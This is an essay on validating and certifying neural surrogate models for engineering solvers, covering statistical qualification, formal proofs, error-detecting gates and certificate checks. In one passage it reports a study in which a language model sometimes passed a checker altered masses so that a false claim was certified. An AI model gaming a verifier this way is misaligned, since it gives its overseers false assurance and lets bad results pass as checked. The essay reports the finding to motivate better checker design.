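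*A trust-region framework for optimization using Hermite kernel surrogate models* (2025) explains that the region is shrunk because a surrogate may well be more accurate over a smaller range. *Robust Airfoil Design Optimization via a Bilevel Model-Based Methodology* (2026) uses two thresholds for *r* when designing an aircraft wing section, as in the bracket example. It also sets a minimum region size so that noise in the results cannot shrink the region to nothing. Rejected designs still join the data for the next surrogate.

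The comparison with the solver is essential. *Adaptive Reduced-Basis Trust-Region Methods for Defect Identification in Elastic Materials* (2026) warns that staying inside the trust region does not by itself guarantee an improvement, because the surrogate and the full model agree there only up to some error. For example, a predicted gain of 3 MPa means little if the surrogate is often wrong by 10 MPa.

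Trust-region methods have a mathematical guarantee that simple re-running lacks. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues prove in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* that their method converges to a solution of the original, expensive problem from any starting design. Such proofs usually require the surrogate to match the solver's value and slope at the current design, which a neural network trained on an archive of old simulations will not do without extra work. The solution may also be only a local optimum, meaning no small change improves it, although a quite different bracket might be better. Each step depends on the last solver result, so the engineer has to run the steps in sequence, whereas ten finalists can run on ten machines overnight.

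### Giving the solver a better starting point

A surrogate can also speed up the solver without deciding anything about the design. A stress analysis starts from a trial solution, often the unloaded part with zero displacement everywhere. The engineer can start from the surrogate's predicted displacements instead.

The solver then corrects these displacements in the usual way until the forces balance to within a tolerance. If each round multiplies the error by a factor *q* below 1, the number of rounds needed is about

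*k* = ln(starting error / permitted error) / ln(1 / *q*)

The surrogate's error affects only the starting guess, and so only the number of rounds the solver needs. If each round halves the error, a guess ten times worse adds three or four rounds, and the final answer is as accurate as before. Vemparala describes a version for very large models, in which the solver splits the part into pieces and a network supplies the starting values inside the pieces and where they meet. A physics-based correction usually follows.

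Starting the solver from a surrogate's prediction works for a well-posed problem, one with a single solution that changes only slightly when the inputs do. A bracket that stays elastic under a steady load is an example. A thin panel that can buckle to either side has more than one solution, and a poor guess could lead the solver to the wrong one, where the forces also balance. The state of metal that has yielded depends on the order in which the loads were applied, so an engineer cannot simply start from a prediction of the final state. If the solver's tolerance is loose, it may also accept the surrogate's answer with hardly any correction.

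The oil-well paper uses the surrogate's best control plan as the starting point for an optimiser that improves the plan using the full simulator. A bad starting plan cannot make the simulator's evaluations less accurate, but it can leave the optimiser at a worse local optimum, so the surrogate's error may reduce the quality of the final plan as well as lengthen the search.

The solver finishes every case, so it checks every prediction. This also makes the method too slow to rank thousands of brackets in an afternoon, so firms that want a surrogate for searching will still need one of the other methods.

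### Good designs that never reach the solver

Critics of the view can point out that the solver corrects only one kind of mistake. It catches a bad bracket on the shortlist, but it is never run on a good bracket that the surrogate ranked too low.

Suppose one better bracket, with a true stress of 235 MPa, is added to the thousand at 250 MPa. If the engineer re-runs the ten brackets with the lowest predicted stress, the better one has only about a 20% chance of being among them. Re-running 100 raises the chance to nearly 60%. A 95% chance requires re-running about 560, which costs 112,000 euros and means the surrogate saves less than half the work.

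Shukla and colleagues used a surrogate to evaluate 1,001 nose shapes that should produce no lift when flying straight ahead. They excluded the 41% for which the surrogate predicted lift too far from zero. They say this test identifies shapes on which the surrogate is inconsistent, rather than shapes that would fly badly.

A poor surrogate can also steer a search away from good designs. In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026), a search for designs that block a certain band of frequencies produced significantly worse results when it relied on the surrogate alone than when it used the solver for every candidate. When the task was to let a band through, the surrogate-only search still found good designs, perhaps because they were more common in the design space. Re-running the final designs in the solver would have exposed the poor results in the blocking task,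 but it would not have found the better designs that the search had missed.

This objection matters little for safety. Missing a better design usually means using some extra steel, as in the earlier bracket example, and the bracket the firm does build has still passed the solver. The objection is stronger against the commercial case for surrogates, which depends on finding better designs. A firm can reduce the loss by running the solver on a random sample of rejected designs. Twenty such runs would almost certainly miss a single outstanding bracket, but they would show whether the surrogate's predictions are generally too high.

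### When there is no time for a solver

The other main objection is that some surrogates, such as Flexcompute's model for docking spacecraft, have to give an answer at once. A solver result that arrives hours later would come after the manoeuvre was over. A surrogate that adjusts a moulding machine between one part and the next can't wait for a solver either.

Before a moulding run, engineers can still use the solver to check the planned settings and the most extreme adjustments the controller may make. Afterwards, they can use it to re-run a sample of the predictions the surrogate made in use, and stop the machine if the errors are too large. But at 500 covers an hour, the machine would make a thousand covers before a two-hour solver run revealed a bad setting.

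If an engineer checks a surrogate against the solver at 200 points across the operating range and then lets the controller rely on the surrogate between them, the surrogate decides the cases that arise in use, and the engineer is trusting it on the evidence of those 200 points. Someone who insists that the solver must decide every case has to keep surrogates out of such controllers, or allow them only where a separate safeguard, such as a pressure limit or an emergency stop, would prevent harm from a wrong prediction.

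## The view that a surrogate can be qualified for a stated range of use

Engineers rely on approximations that nobody checks case by case. To estimate how long a wing part will last, for example, they usually apply Miner's rule, which adds up the damage from each load cycle as if the order of the cycles made no difference. The rule isn't quite accurate, so aircraft makers allow a margin for its errors. Some engineers think a surrogate can be accepted on similar terms. A firm would declare the surrogate's domain of validity, test it on enough cases within that domain, and then use its predictions as evidence without running the solver each time.

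In the bracket example, the firm might claim with 95% confidence that, for steel brackets within set limits on wall thickness, corner radius and load, at least 99% of predictions are no more than 30 MPa below the solver's answer. The engineer would then accept brackets with a predicted stress of up to 220 MPa. The claim covers only the difference between surrogate and solver, so the solver's own error needs a separate allowance.

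Much of the published work comes from aircraft makers. Airbus set up an internal working group on the verification and validation of surrogates for loads and stress. One reason for the interest is that the physics models that authorities have validated need too much memory and computing time to run on board an aircraft, so a system that needs their results in flight has to use a surrogate (Ducoffe, 2022, *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*).

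### The Airbus validation pipeline

*Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024), published as part of that group's work, describes a ten-step validation procedure developed by Airbus and the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid. The steps run from assembling the data to putting an error band around each prediction. The paper's example is a network that predicts how close a fuselage panel is to failing. The network computes six reserve factors, one for each way the panel can fail, such as buckling, from 26 inputs describing the loads, the manoeuvre and the position on the fuselage. A reserve factor of 0 means extreme risk and 5 means very low risk.

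Developers often put a random 80% of the data into the training set and the other 20% into the test set. With many inputs, a random split can leave the two sets unlike each other, so Lacasa and colleagues check it. They sort the cases into about 800 groups by their categorical inputs, such as position on the fuselage, and use a statistical test to compare how the training and test cases are spread over the groups. Within each group, they then measure the distance from every test case to its nearest training case and compare it with the distances between neighbouring training cases. A test case whose distance is among the shortest 2.5% is too easy, because it nearly duplicates a training case. One whose distance is among the longest 2.5% lies in a gap in the data. They accept the split when at least 95% of test cases fall between these limits. This threshold is demanding, because two sets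 drawn from the same population would score about 95% on average and could miss it by chance.

The network's R² for one failure mode was 0.999 on about a million test cases. Lacasa and colleagues still examined the individual errors and their signs, because overestimating a reserve factor hides a danger, while underestimating it only wastes material. They compared the errors with the normal, Laplace and Cauchy distributions, and statistical tests rejected all three. The first two predicted too few extreme errors and the Cauchy far too many. At least one industrial surrogate therefore has the kind of heavy-tailed errors that made the bracket's checking threshold so uncertain.

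They sort the test errors by one input at a time to find regions of poor accuracy. The errors were small for most stringers (the stiffeners that run along the fuselage) but scattered much more widely for a few. Tests for differences between stringers in the average error and in the spread of errors both gave p-values below 0.005. The errors showed no steady trend with one of the loads, but after they divided the load's range into intervals, they found that the average error differed between intervals, with a p-value of 0.01. If the tests are independent, trying all 26 inputs gives a 23% chance of finding at least one p-value that low by luck, so the result for the load is only a reason to look more closely.

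A weak region may also lie at a particular combination of inputs, and 26 inputs can be combined in about 67 million ways. Lacasa and colleagues suggest asking an expert which combinations matter, or shuffling one input at a time across the test cases to see which increases the error most. Developers can then add training data in the weak regions, or change the training so that errors count for more at low reserve factors, where the panel is closest to failing. In this example, the errors were already smaller at low reserve factors.

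The last step puts a band around each prediction, based on past errors. Lacasa and colleagues compute one band from all errors, one from errors at similar outputs, and one for each input from errors at similar values of that input, for a total of 28 bands per prediction. The three they show each covered about 95% of the cases set aside to check them. They mistakenly describe using only the overlap of all the bands as the most conservative choice. A cautious engineer would use the widest band, because the overlap is never wider than the narrowest one. The overlap therefore cannot contain the true value more often than any single band does, and will probably contain it less often.

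### A pipeline for fatigue life

In *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025), Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues applied these methods to the wing of a tactical aircraft, with a team from Airbus Defence and Space. The usual calculation simulates the airflow and the structure for every segment of a mission, reconstructs the load cycles and adds up the damage. Their pipeline replaces most of this with three networks. The first takes the location on the wing and six flight parameters, such as airspeed, altitude and mass, and predicts four stresses. For taxiing, a polynomial in the fuel weight is enough. The other two networks convert the stresses into damage, one for the large ground-to-air load cycle of each flight and one for gusts and manoeuvres. Miner's rule then gives the number of flights until a detectable crack forms.

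The data cover 38 wing locations, seven missions and four levels of local stress concentration, or 1,064 combinations before filtering. For each location, Ladrón and colleagues trained on five missions, tuned the networks on a sixth and tested on the seventh. A random split could have put near-copies of the test cases into the training set.

The first network's average error in flight was between 0.5% and 1.2%, depending on the type of stress. Later steps were less accurate, partly because damage rises steeply with stress:

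| Predicted quantity | Average error | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from the ground–air cycle | 8.1% | 3.7% | 81% |
| Damage from gusts and manoeuvres | 9.5% | 4.9% | 202% |
| Fatigue life, all cases | 11.4% | 3.6% | 425% |
| Fatigue life, 1,000 to 1 million flights | 4.0% | 2.9% | 17.7% |

An error of 425% must be an overestimate, with a predicted life more than five times the true one. It does no harm here, because the true life was over a million flights, far more than any aircraft makes. Ladrón and colleagues leave out such long lives when they set their error band. For the rest, a band of 13.5% either side covered 95.24% of the test cases, which would be 80 out of 84. With so few cases, the true coverage could be between 88% and 99%. If the pipeline predicts 20,000 flights, the lower end of the band for the true life is 17,300. That 13.5% margin is small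 compared with the scatter factor, often three or more, by which engineers already divide a calculated life to allow for differences between samples of the same metal.

The evidence for the split between training and test data is weaker. Of 121 test cases, three were too close to the training data and eight were too far from it. The remaining 91% fell short of the 95% that Lacasa and colleagues require. The spread of two inputs, the number of flights and the flight time, also differed significantly between the training and test sets. Ladrón and colleagues still judge the split adequate. The average error was 10.2% for the eight distant cases and 0.8% for the three close ones, so the mix of cases affects the test score. The stress predictions were also mostly less accurate for one mission, whose altitudes and masses partly differed from those of the other six.

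They use "certifiable" to mean that they have validated the pipeline statistically, in line with efforts to make such tools acceptable to aviation authorities. They do not claim that an authority has certified it, and they present it as a complement to conventional simulation.

### How many test cases a claim needs

Suppose an engineer decides beforehand what counts as an unacceptable error, then tests the surrogate on *n* independent cases and finds none. If the surrogate really made such errors at a rate *p*, the chance of a clean test would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The engineer can reject that rate with 95% confidence once this chance is 5% or less, which requires

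*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 1% the result is 299 cases, and for 0.1% it is 2,995.

| Share of predictions shown to be acceptable | Cases needed, with no unacceptable error | Cost at 200 euros a run |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 59,800 euros |
| 99.6% | 748 | 149,600 euros |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 599,000 euros |
| 99.996% | about 75,000 | 15 million euros |

A solver check starts to pay for itself when the chance that a prediction is wrong reaches 0.4% if a bad bracket would fail as a prototype, or 0.004% if it would fail in the field. The 99.6% and 99.996% rows match these thresholds. But the thresholds apply to a single prediction, while a clean test limits only the average error rate. A surrogate can pass with an average error rate of 0.3% and still be wrong far more often for one kind of bracket.

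A surrogate must be much better than the claim requires to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate of unacceptable errors is 0.5%, half of what the 99% claim allows, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without one. For a 95% chance of passing, the rate must be about one in 5,800. An engineer who finds one unacceptable error can't simply add cases until the overall result looks acceptable. A plan that allows one such error must set the number of cases at 473 from the start.

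If its errors are normally distributed, the bracket surrogate underestimates the stress by more than 20 MPa in 2.3% of cases, so it would almost certainly fail a 299-case test with that tolerance. With a tolerance of 30 MPa, it would pass about two times in three. The engineer would then have to keep the predicted stress at or below 220 MPa. This takes about 14% more steel than designing the bracket to 250 MPa, which adds roughly 27,000 euros to the cost of 100,000 brackets. A solver run costs 200 euros, so qualification makes little sense for one bracket. It becomes worthwhile when the surrogate replaces more solver runs than its training and testing used, or when there is no time to run a solver.

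The cases also have to be independent. If all 121 of the fatigue pipeline's test cases had been acceptable, the formula would support a claim of 97.6%. But the cases for one location and mission differ only in stress concentration and start from the same predicted stresses, so their errors are probably correlated. If only the 38 location-mission pairs count as independent, the figure drops to 92.4%.

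### Why the test cases must come from actual use

A test with no failures supports a claim only about the population from which the engineer drew the cases. Suppose the surrogate fails whenever the wall thickness is in the thinnest 5% of its range and the load is in the heaviest 5%. Only 0.25% of an evenly spread set of brackets would meet both conditions, and a test of 299 such brackets would have a 47% chance of including none of them. But designers who want the lightest bracket for a heavy load look for exactly this combination. If 30% of the designs they check have it, the surrogate fails on 30% of the designs they check.

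Yeh's power-module design searches drifted to the edges of the permitted range in this way. An engineer who qualifies a surrogate for use in design searches should therefore test it on designs that searches have returned.

In fuel-tank safety, the certification process largely defines the population. To certify a system that feeds nitrogen-enriched air into the tanks so that the vapour cannot ignite, a manufacturer simulates more than 10,000 flights and calculates how much of the time the fleet's tanks are flammable. Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues at Ghent University and Boeing trained networks on 75% of 12,000 such flights and tested them on the rest (*Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*). The networks predict temperatures and oxygen levels in the tanks, and a separate calculation uses these to classify each minute as flammable or not. With the averaged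 predictions of several networks, this calculation flagged 98.6% of the flammable minutes, and 97.5% of the minutes it flagged were flammable. Certification depends on the fleet's total exposure, so misses and false alarms partly cancel. These two percentages imply that the predicted total is about 1% too high, which errs on the safe side.

Maintenance flights start with unusual oxygen levels. When Heidari and colleagues left them out of the training data, the networks' predictions differed from one another more for these flights than for ordinary ones. The researchers also found that the networks' error estimates were occasionally overconfident, and they call the work an initial step.

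### Surrogates that never underestimate

If underestimating is the only dangerous error, an engineer can try to rule it out. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) shows how to build a network whose output is never below the reference anywhere in a stated domain. The reference has to be monotonic, meaning that moving any one input in a particular direction never lowers the output. In the bracket, for example, more load raises the peak stress and a thicker wall lowers it.

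The engineer divides the domain into boxes. One box might hold loads from 10 to 11 kilonewtons and walls from 5 to 5.5 mm. The stress is highest at the hardest corner, with 11 kilonewtons on a 5 mm wall, where the solver gives, say, 240 MPa. The engineer trains the network to predict at least 240 MPa at the easiest corner, with 10 kilonewtons on a 5.5 mm wall. The network is monotonic too, because its developers allow no negative weights, after reversing inputs such as wall thickness. So for every bracket *x* in the box,

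surrogate(*x*) ≥ surrogate(easiest corner) ≥ solver(hardest corner) ≥ solver(*x*)

This makes the network less accurate. If stress is proportional to load and inversely proportional to wall thickness, the true stress at the easiest corner is about 198 MPa, and the network overestimates it by at least 42 MPa. Halving both sides of the box reduces this minimum error to 22 MPa but requires four times as many boxes. With six inputs, halving every side requires 64 times as many.

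Gauffriau and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft simulation with six inputs. The simulation's output determines whether the aircraft may carry out an action. An ordinary network had a typical error of 3.3 but overestimated in only 65% of cases. The guaranteed network had a typical error of 309, and with it the aircraft would carry out the action less often, but only when it was safe.

They also trained an ordinary network on values raised by 300. Its typical error was 303, and it overestimated in 100% of 75,000 random test cases. If the 100% is not rounded, this supports an underestimation rate below one in 25,000 for cases drawn the same way. The proof covers every case, with nearly the same loss of accuracy. But a firm that accepted statistical evidence could have tried a margin much smaller than 300.

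The guarantee holds only relative to the reference, which may itself contain errors. Many references are also not monotonic. For example, moving a bolt hole steadily to the left may first lower the bracket's peak stress and then raise it. Later work has concentrated on proving that an already trained network is monotonic. *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues, 2024) applies such an analysis to a network that estimates braking distance. If a heavier aircraft needs more runway, for instance, the network should never predict a shorter distance for it. Proving monotonicity rules out one kind of absurd answer, but a monotonic network can still underestimate every distance.

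### Proofs of local stability

A surrogate's output should also not change sharply when its inputs barely change. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that predict 81 stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 loads. It defines a network as stable at a test case if changing each load by up to 5% changes each stress by no more than 5%. For small stresses, of 10 or less on the network's scale, the limit is a change of 1.

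Airbus used to check this by sampling random changes. But if each of the 216 loads is either 5% higher or 5% lower, there are already about 10⁶⁵ combinations. Ducoffe and colleagues use three methods in turn:

- They search for a small change that breaks the limit. If they find one, the network is unstable at that case and they stop.
- For the remaining cases, they calculate outer bounds on how far each stress could move. If the bounds are within the limit, the network is stable there. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the bounds may be too wide.
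- They write the undecided cases as an optimisation problem in which each neuron is either on or off. Solving it settles the question, unless the computer runs out of time.

The slow exact method is therefore needed only for cases that the faster methods do not resolve. The networks were research prototypes, less mature than the ones Airbus was preparing for use.

A stability proof does not show that the predictions are right, because a network that predicted 100 MPa for every input would be perfectly stable. A failed proof does not always mean that the network is bad, either. If one load adds 100 MPa at some point and another subtracts 80 MPa, the stress is 20 MPa, and changing each load by 5% can move it by 9 MPa, or 45%. An accurate network would break the limit there, and engineers would have to set a different limit for that stress. The proofs also apply only close to the chosen test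 cases, not in the space between them.

Regulators and suppliers have taken up the same two properties, stability and monotonicity. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint project of the European aviation regulator and Collins Aerospace, applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings, as one source of evidence for what EASA calls learning assurance. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) lists partial monotonicity and local stability as requirements for surrogates. Networks that estimate remaining life are still test problems for proof software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes three from Collins for aircraft components, and the stability and monotonicity properties to be proved are again local.

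### Many inputs, unfamiliar designs and retraining

The zero-failure formula does not depend on the number of inputs, so 299 clean cases drawn from actual use support the same 99% figure whether a surrogate has 4 inputs or 216. The number of inputs does matter for claims about particular regions of the domain, because most regions contain no test case. Dividing each of 26 inputs into a low and a high half gives 67 million cells, and a million test cases leave at least 98% of them empty. Critics can therefore object that no test set covers a domain with dozens of inputs. Lacasa and colleagues point out that loads are often correlated, so real cases may occupy a much smaller space than the number of inputs suggests. But a new kind of aircraft or manoeuvre can break the correlation.

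Designers also use surrogates to explore designs outside the domain. The simplest safeguard is software that rejects any input outside the range of the training data, but Lacasa and colleagues consider this too loose, and it lets through unfamiliar combinations of permitted values. A stricter rule accepts only cases that are weighted averages of training cases. Checking this takes a lot of computation when there are many input variables, and the rule still accepts cases that fall in gaps within the data. Lacasa and colleagues also propose training a second model to detect inputs on which the surrogate is likely to be wrong, but a firm would then have to qualify that model as well.

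Retraining produces a different network, so the old test results do not apply to it. The engineer can test the new version on the same 299 cases only if those cases did not influence the retraining. The Airbus pipeline makes this condition easy to violate because it sends developers back to add data wherever the test errors were large. Developers who do this need fresh cases for the final test. Choosing among versions causes a similar error. If a firm tries ten versions that each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes a 299-case test.

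A firm that retrains monthly and tests every version on fresh cases would spend about 720,000 euros a year on the bracket's solver runs. It could instead freeze the qualified version and save up improvements for an annual release. Proofs are cheaper to renew. To renew the proof that a surrogate never underestimates, the engineer only has to check the new network's signs and its values at the corners of the boxes, and can reuse the old solver results as long as the domain and the solver stay the same.

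## The view that every prediction should be checked as it is made

Even if a surrogate makes no errors in a 299-case test, the engineer cannot tell from that result whether it is wrong about today's bracket. Some researchers conclude that evidence about a model's average performance can never show whether a particular answer is right. They would test each answer as the surrogate produces it, use it if it passes, and otherwise fall back on something slower or more cautious. The fallback is usually a solver, but when there is no time to run one, it could be a stored answer or a safe setting, such as the last settings an engineer approved for a moulding machine.

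Dovelos (2026) argues in *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* that rough estimates of a simulation's error were acceptable while an expert chose the mesh and looked over each result. In automated design loops no expert does this, so "the evidence of accuracy has to come with each result".

The idea is older than surrogates, since computer scientists have long written programs that return evidence with their answers. Finding the factors of 1,147 takes some searching, but if a program answers 31 × 37, anyone can confirm it with one multiplication, without trusting the program. Few engineering predictions are this easy to check, though some of the methods below come closer than others.

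### Gates that look for unfamiliar cases

A gate decides, case by case, whether to use the surrogate's answer or to run the solver. Many gates measure how far the new case lies from the training data. A common measure, which also picks up unusual combinations of inputs, is the Mahalanobis distance:

*d*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

Here *x* is the list of inputs and *μ* is the list of their averages in the training data. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. With a single input, *d* is the number of standard deviations between that input and its average.

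Suppose the walls of the training brackets average 6 mm, with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and the loads average 8 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 2. Wall thickness and load have a correlation of 0.8, so thicker walls usually go with heavier loads. A bracket with a 7 mm wall and a load of 10 kilonewtons then has a distance of about 1.1. With a 5 mm wall and the same load, the distance is 3.2, although 5 mm is no further from the average than 7 mm. If the training data are normally distributed, fewer than 1% of them lie that far out. A gate with a threshold of 3 would send this bracket to the solver.

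The formula treats the training data as one roughly elliptical cloud. If a firm's archive consists of thin aircraft brackets and thick pump brackets, the average falls between them. A bracket of medium thickness, unlike anything in the archive, then gets a distance near zero.

*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) applies the distance to the surrogate's output. The surrogate predicts how an accident unfolds, and the screen averages the distance over all the predicted states, using statistics from 9,900 training scenarios. It leaves out on-off variables, such as whether a safety system is running, because covariance means little for them. A small distance cannot rule out a large error, because a wrong prediction can stay close to the training states and the averaging can hide a brief departure from them.

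Other gates measure disagreement between several networks, which an engineer trains on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks' predictions have to agree where data are plentiful, but they differ elsewhere. The networks can also all make the same mistake, such as missing the stress at the edge of a hole because no bracket in the training data had a hole.

Lakshmanan and Chopra get a similar signal from one network. It predicts the state of a system after a time *T* twice, in one step and in two steps of *T*/2. In the real system both routes lead to the same state. Suppose the surrogate's error is at most *ε* for either length of step, and the real system magnifies a small difference by at most a factor *L* over the shorter one. Then the two answers can differ by at most

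*ε* + *Lε* + *ε* = (2 + *L*) *ε*

The first *ε* is the error of the single long step. *Lε* is the error of the first short step after the second has magnified it, and the last *ε* is the second short step's own error. If a surrogate is accurate, its long-step and short-step predictions must therefore agree, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. A network that returned every input unchanged would show perfect agreement, and Lakshmanan and Chopra's network learned to do this when they trained it for agreement alone. They therefore train against solver results and use disagreement only as a warning.

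By default, their gate sends a case to the solver if its disagreement exceeds that of 75% of the validation cases. The solver recomputes the whole case, because recomputing only the doubtful region would require extra code to join the two solutions at its edge. The warning failed for a bouncing ball when gravity and wall conditions were far outside the training range. The surrogate predicted the wrong number of collisions, and at one prediction interval the disagreement ranked the errors worse than chance.

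Checking each prediction can also miss small errors that add up. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* simulates a collapsing star, using a gate to send individual grid cells to the exact solver. The gate caught the large errors that would have crashed the simulation but was poor at detecting small ones. The small errors were all in the same direction, and after 6,000 steps the density was 19.9% too low. A gate that judges each case separately does not limit the error in the cases it accepts, either individually or in total.

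### Physical laws as an outside check

A gate can also test the answer against physics. For example, the predicted stresses in a bracket should balance the loads, and a program can calculate the leftover force, or residual, at each point without solving the equations. *NeuroForge* (2026) presents an airflow surrogate that computes such residuals for its own predictions and is meant to send doubtful regions to a solver. In the current release, a placeholder only reports what would have been sent, so the user gets a warning but not an improved prediction.

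The same residual can mean a small error in one part and a large error in another. A leftover force that hardly moves a solid steel block can bend a long, thin strip by several millimetres. The engineer therefore has to know how much error a given residual can imply before judging the prediction.

For simple quantities, a program can calculate the answer. Vyas and Stoev (2026), in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, let a language model propose designs, such as a drone rotor or an electrical filter. A conventional program then uses published equations to compute whether the design meets the goal. It returns "certified", "impossible" or "unknown", and the language model cannot issue a certificate itself. Working with this program, the model reached a certified design for 44 of 50 achievable goals, compared with 26 valid designs when it worked alone.

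Vyas and Stoev also found that a checker can issue false certificates when it takes its inputs from the language model. One task fixed the masses of two orbiting bodies at 36 and 29 solar masses and asked the model to verify that their chirp mass, a particular combination of the two, was 50 solar masses, when it is actually 28.1. The model sometimes gave the checker different masses that made the claim true, and the checker certified it. In tests of this kind, 19 of 45 trials ended in a false certificate. When the checker read the masses from the task and computed the chirp mass itself, there were no false certificates in 80 trials across five subjects. By the zero-failure formula, those 80 trials alone show only that the rate is below about 3.7%. Vyas and Stoev base their claim on the checker's design, which gives the model no way to change the masses.

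The same rule applies to a surrogate. If the software fills in small holes before predicting the stress, the checker must take the shape from the engineer's drawing, not the simplified version. But peak stress in a bracket has no short formula, so a checker that calculated it directly would have to do the same work as the solver. A useful check has to bound the error with much less computation.

### How a certificate bounds an unknown error

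A certificate is extra output from which an independent program can compute a guaranteed bound on the error of one prediction. A small circuit shows how this is possible without knowing the right answer. A 1-ohm resistor is followed by two resistors in parallel, of 3 and 6 ohms. The total resistance is exactly 3 ohms, but suppose nobody has worked that out. An unreliable program guesses two things:

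- With 1 volt across the circuit, 0.3 volts drop over the first resistor and 0.7 over the pair. (The true figures are 0.33 and 0.67.)
- With 1 ampere through the circuit, 0.6 amperes take the 3-ohm path and 0.4 the 6-ohm path. (The true figures are 0.67 and 0.33.)

Both guesses are wrong, but the voltages add up to 1 volt and the currents to 1 ampere. The true voltages dissipate the least power of any that add up correctly, and the same holds for currents. The guessed voltages dissipate 0.3²/1 + 0.7²/3 + 0.7²/6 = 0.335 watts, so the resistance is at least 1/0.335, or 2.985 ohms. The guessed currents dissipate 1²×1 + 0.6²×3 + 0.4²×6 = 3.04 watts, so the resistance is at most 3.04 ohms. Worse guesses would widen the interval, but it would still contain the true value.

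Dovelos uses the same principle for the impedance of an electrode in heart tissue. The solver, or any other program, returns two fields:

- a potential (the voltage at every point) that has exactly the prescribed values on the electrode and at the ground;
- a current that conserves charge exactly and does not cross insulating walls.

Only the true solution satisfies both sets of conditions and also obeys Ohm's law, which ties the current to the slope of the potential. Let *η* be the total amount by which the two returned fields break Ohm's law. By a theorem that Prager and Synge published for elastic bodies in 1947,

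(error of the potential)² + (error of the current)² = *η*²

where an energy average over the whole domain measures all three quantities. This is Pythagoras' theorem, with the two errors as the short sides of a right-angled triangle. Neither error can exceed *η*, and a program can calculate *η* without knowing the true solution. For a bracket that stays elastic, the corresponding fields would be a displacement that respects the fixed bolts and a stress in exact balance with the loads.

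The checker compares the boundary values with a written specification of the problem, integrates the two fields exactly, and returns an interval for the impedance that allows for the checker's own rounding errors. It never runs a solver. According to Dovelos, the specification takes about 220 lines of code and the checker about 790. The engineer has to trust this code and two existing software libraries, but not the solver. A faster version of the checker, about 600 lines longer, took 1.1 seconds to check a result that had taken 9.5 seconds to compute.

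The checker rejects any field that breaks the constraints. It refutes the solver's reported impedance if that value lies outside the interval. If the interval is too wide to confirm the value to within 0.1%, the value remains unsupported.

Many solvers return only a potential, so a separate program has to construct the current, which takes about as long as another solver run. Certifying a surrogate this way uses up most of the time it saved, so a surrogate should predict both the potential and the current.

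### What the certificates caught

The true impedance in Dovelos's test problem is about 93.95 ohms. All five solvers with a planted one-line bug had passed a mesh refinement study, and none passed the certificate check:

| One-line bug | Impedance reported (ohms) | Certificate check |
|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 | Rejected |
| Voltage applied only to the electrode's bottom face | 390.9 | Rejected |
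| Tissue and blood conductivities swapped | 136.7 | Refuted (interval 88.62 to 93.98) |
| Weighting for the round geometry missing | 0.393 | Refuted (interval 40.34 to 93.98) |
| Factor of 2π missing in the current | 590.0 | Refuted (interval 93.90 to 93.98) |

The bug in the first row came to light only because the potential did not have the prescribed value at the top boundary.

Language models had written three solvers, and Dovelos planted these bugs in the only correct one, which was by Claude Opus 5.5. The checker certified the original program's impedance to within 0.1%. The open model Qwen 3.8 wrote the other two solvers. One never solved the equation and reported about 0.00006 ohms. Its interval ran from almost zero to 93.98 ohms, which was too wide to support that value, though anyone looking at the value would also have seen that it was wrong. The other crashed, so there was no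 result to certify.

The interval for FEniCSx, a widely used finite-element package, was the same as for Dovelos's own solver on the same grid, about 0.0000015 ohms wide. When FEniCSx used its own mesh, which was too coarse at the electrode's edge, the interval widened to 93.81–93.95 ohms but still contained the true value. In a mesh study of similar quality, the usual error band missed the true value by 0.0004 ohms, though a band with a more cautious safety factor would have included it.

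The surrogates that did best work with a few fixed patterns, called a reduced basis. Dovelos extracted six patterns per field from 17 solver runs with different ratios of blood to tissue conductivity, and a small network predicts how much of each pattern to mix. The method builds in the boundary conditions, so every mixture satisfies them. Another surrogate also varied the electrode's length and used 64 runs. Dovelos compared the certified intervals with 90% conformal intervals, which are error bands set from past errors on the assumption that new cases resemble the old:

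| Both surrogates together | Inside the training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Certified intervals that contain the true value | 18 of 18 | 14 of 14 |
| Width of the certified intervals | at most 0.0021% | 0.3% to 25% |
| Conformal intervals that contain the true value | 17 of 18 | 0 of 14 |

An engineer who gets a wide certified interval outside the training range knows to run the solver, so the certificate also helps decide when to use the surrogate's prediction. It is equally valid for the design that a search picks as best, even though the surrogate's prediction for that design is usually too optimistic.

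The surrogate with one input also predicted the impedance directly. The checker refuted this prediction in all 12 tests. The prediction was wrong by up to 0.9% inside the training range and by 19% to 140% outside it. The impedance calculated from the same surrogate's potential was wrong by at most about 0.0001% inside the range. An engineer should therefore calculate the quantity of interest from the certified fields, even if the surrogate also predicts it directly.

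Fourier neural operators, a popular kind of network that here freely predicts the value at every grid point, did badly. One had a typical error of only 0.36 millivolts in a test with 1 volt on the electrode, but the impedance calculated from its potential was 98% to 99% too low, and the certified interval was at least a thousand times as wide as the impedance itself. The current depends on differences between neighbouring values, and some grid cells at the electrode's edge are only nanometres thick, so a tiny error across them produces an enormous false current. Stress depends in the same way on differences between neighbouring displacements.

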